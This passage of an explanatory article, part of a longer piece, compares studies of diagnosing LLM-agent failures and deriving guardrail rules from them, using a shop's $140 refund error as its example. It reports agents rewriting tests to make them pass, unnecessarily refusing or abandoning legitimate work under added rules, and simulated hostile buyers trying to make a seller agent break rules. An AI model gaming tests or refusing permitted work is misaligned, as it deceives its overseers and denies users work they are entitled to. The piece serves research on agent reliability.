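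| Critical failure | τ-bench (%) | Flash (%) | Magentic-One (%) | Could a rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation: malformed tool call | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | Usually |
| Guardrails triggered: a safety policy or website blocks the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | Usually |
| System failure: a tool is unreachable | 3.4 | 14.3 | 2.3 | Usually |
| Plan adherence failure: the agent skips or adds steps | 10.3 | 23.8 | 18.2 | Sometimes |
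| Invention of information | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | Sometimes |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 24.1 | 33.3 | 34.1 | Sometimes |
| Intent–plan misalignment: the agent misunderstands the goal | 24.1 | 0 | 9.1 | Rarely |
| Under-specified intent: necessary information is missing | 27.6 | 19.0 | 0 | Rarely |
| Intent not supported: no tool can do the task | 6.9 | 0 | 6.8 | Rarely |

Failures marked "usually" tend to produce an explicit signal, such as an error code or a refusal. For those marked "sometimes", a program needs something to compare the agent's output with. It can recount T-shirts or reject a file path that no tool has returned, but it can't check every conclusion an agent draws from a web page. Failures marked "rarely" mostly depend on what the user wanted. In one τ-bench run, the simulated user asked for a black lamp without saying which of several they meant.

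Adding up the numbers of runs gives these shares:

| Could a rule catch it? | τ-bench (%) | Flash (%) | Magentic-One (%) | All 115 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | 6.9 | 14.3 | 22.7 | 15.7 |
| Sometimes | 34.5 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Rarely | 58.6 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 27.8 |

More than half of the failures are in the middle group, so the value of rules depends heavily on whether someone thought of the right comparison. The $140 refund also belongs in that group.

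The classification of intent–plan misalignment is the least certain. In one of these runs, the agent tried to cancel a single item but cancelled the customer's whole order. A rule requiring the customer to confirm "cancel the entire order" might have prevented this. If the whole category moved from "rarely" to "sometimes", the share of τ-bench failures that rules could rarely catch would fall from 58.6% to 34.5%. The τ-bench runs came from GPT-4o, and newer models may fail in other ways.

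### What the violations add

Barke and colleagues gave the same judge different inputs to measure the effect of the violations. The table shows how often the judge identified the exact critical step, with GPT-5 as the model and constraints generated step by step.

| Runs | Judge alone (%) | With checklist (%) | With violations (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9 | 30.8 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
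| Flash | 80.2 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Magentic-One | 32.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
| RelWork | 51.9 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

Violations added 12.8 percentage points on τ-bench and 9.6 on RelWork, but only 1.5 each on Flash and Magentic-One. Flash runs have a median of three steps, which leaves little room for improvement. In the long Magentic-One runs, the checklist and violations together brought the judge's wrong answers closer to the labelled step, reducing the average distance from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

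Microsoft reported larger gains for the February version: 23.6 points in finding the step and 22.9 in identifying the type of failure. These gains are over other prompting methods, so they include the effect of a different judge prompt. On the current τ-bench runs, an adapted Who&When judge found 18.8% of the steps. AgentRx's own judge found 29.9% without the violations and 42.7% with them, so the violations account for roughly half of the difference.

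The published results also use whichever version of AgentRx did best on each set of runs. On Flash, the best version for finding the step used the checklist but no violations. A team with new logs wouldn't know in advance which version to choose.

The way AgentRx generates constraints can also affect accuracy. On RelWork, writing all the constraints at once from the full trace, instead of step by step, cut accuracy with violations from 61.5% to 47.4%, below the accuracy of the judge alone. On τ-bench and Magentic-One, the two methods gave similar results.

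Violations helped the judge with some types of failure much more than others. On τ-bench, adding them to the checklist raised the share of misalignment failures that the judge labelled correctly from 5.6% to 61.1%, and the share of misread tool outputs from 66.7% to 100%. The judge never correctly identified invented information, under-specified intent or unsupported requests, with or without violations. The misalignment result suggests that constraints can detect more of these failures than the classification above assumes. However, AgentRx writes some of its constraints after the run, when it has the trace.

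The benefit also depends on the judge. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, violations alone lowered step accuracy on τ-bench from 29.1% to 27.4%, but violations and the checklist together raised it to 34.2%. Current models may need these aids less than o3 or GPT-5.

Diagnosing a run cost $0.05 with the judge alone and $0.18 with constraints generated in one go. Writing the constraints accounted for about 81% of the higher figure. At that rate, 1,000 diagnoses would cost only $180, while human annotators would need about 370 hours. Accuracy is the more serious limitation, because AgentRx still missed the exact step in more than half of the runs on τ-bench and Magentic-One.

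### Turning a diagnosis into a permanent rule

Most of AgentRx's dynamic constraints would not work as permanent rules. The T-shirt check applies only to step 7 of one conversation about one product. To reuse it, a developer would have to generalise it, for instance by requiring every stock count in a reply to match the latest tool output.

Huo and colleagues describe a similar problem with feedback to an agent, where a vague diagnosis gives the agent too little to work with and a very specific one may not help with related failures. For the shop, "calculate refunds carefully" would be too vague, and "never refund $140 on order 1042" would prevent only a repeat of the same refund.

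Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, use a format that makes the scope of a rule explicit. Applied to the refund, it could look like this:

```
When:     the agent is about to issue a refund
Do not:   let total refunds exceed the price of the returned items
Unless:   a staff member has approved an extra payment
Instead:  recalculate the amount from the returned items
Apply at: before the payment
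```

Dai and Wang condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 such rules. They tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each with a deliberate problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, abnormal behaviour, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% of runs to 26.7%, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent unnecessarily refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them.

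These rules are instructions in the prompt, so the agent can ignore them. The shop could enforce the refund rule in code instead, which would be more reliable, but any mistake in the rule would also be more disruptive. The shop should therefore test a new rule on legitimate refunds as well as on the failure that prompted it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, show how much such testing can filter out. They had an agent sell goods to simulated buyers, some of whom tried to make it break the rules. When the agent broke a rule, a model proposed a new one. They tested each proposed rule in conversations with three hostile and three ordinary buyers, with and without the rule. To pass, the rule had to stop at least one bad action, leave no violation in the test and block no additional safe steps.

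Only 3 of the 26 families of proposed rules passed, all of them about privacy. On 60 new buyer profiles, the results were:

| Rules added to the fixed ones | Hostile conversations with a violation (%) | Ordinary conversations with a false block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 0 |
| The three that passed | 31.1 | 0 |
| One from each of the 26 families | 28.9 | 13.3 |

Adding the other 23 rules prevented few further violations and interfered with ordinary sales. Each row covers only 45 ordinary conversations, so the 13.3% is six conversations, and the difference could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also gave the seller a deliberately vulnerable prompt, so the violation rates don't apply to a normal deployment.

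A narrow rule worked better in the second test. An agent had ordered stock while an identical order was still on its way, and the resulting rule blocked such duplicates. On two other products, the rule stopped all 12 duplicate orders and allowed all 12 normal ones. It compares two records, as the refund rule does, and doesn't require judging what someone meant.

A new rule may also improve an agent's performance simply by interrupting the agent and making it recheck its work. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested this with rules based on a coding agent's failures. For example, the agent would start a server that shut down when the agent's session ended, so one rule told it to start the server separately and test it again. In a control condition, the agent instead received, at the same moments, a general request to review its work.

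With the real rules, 17 of 28 attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 28 in the control condition and 11 of 28 without any interruption. The content of the rules therefore seems to have mattered, but the 25-point difference between the real rules and the control has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 7 to 46 percentage points. Agarwal and Jain, who co-founded the company that makes the tool, had developed the rules on the same tasks, so the test doesn't show that they work on new ones. They discarded several broad rules, such as general demands for more checking, because runs that triggered them were more likely to go wrong.

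### Failures that no one has seen yet

A common objection is that rules based on past failures miss new ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) gives an example. Three AI tools edited one person's collection of documents and scripts for six weeks, and the author recorded 118 failures. The most common kind was outdated documentation, with 48 cases. Each new automatic check stopped one form of this problem, but another form appeared within one to nine days. Wrong counts appeared after a check was added for files that must change together, and references to scripts by their old names appeared after a check was added for counts.

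The methods in the other studies also miss many failures. In 33 of Dai and Wang's 100 test tasks, the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the rules. The test tasks came from the same collection as the failures used to derive the rules, so the rules could perform worse on new kinds of failure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) likewise builds its three checks around frequent failures, which is a reasonable starting point but leaves rare ones uncovered.

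The objection is weaker for rules that describe a forbidden result instead of a particular mistake. Suppose the shop concluded that the model had confused the order total with the price of the returned item, and banned refunds equal to the order total. This rule would miss a refund of $130 and wrongly block the refund of a customer who returned the whole order. A limit based on the returned items would also catch the $130 refund, whether the cause was a misread price, a lost instruction or a malicious message from the customer. It would still miss other kinds of failure, such as a refund of the correct amount sent to the wrong person, so the shop would need to keep reading logs to find those.

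Old rules can also become unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with a newer model, which completed four of the tasks. In three of those four, the failure did not recur even without its fix. But two of these three don't show that the fix was unnecessary. In one, a written instruction against the mistake was still in place, and in the other, the model never attempted the dangerous command that the fix blocks.

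Such replays are cheap, at about $3.55 for 30 sessions, but each version of a task ran only three times, too few to rule out an occasional failure. The shop would need many more replays before removing a rule that protects payments.
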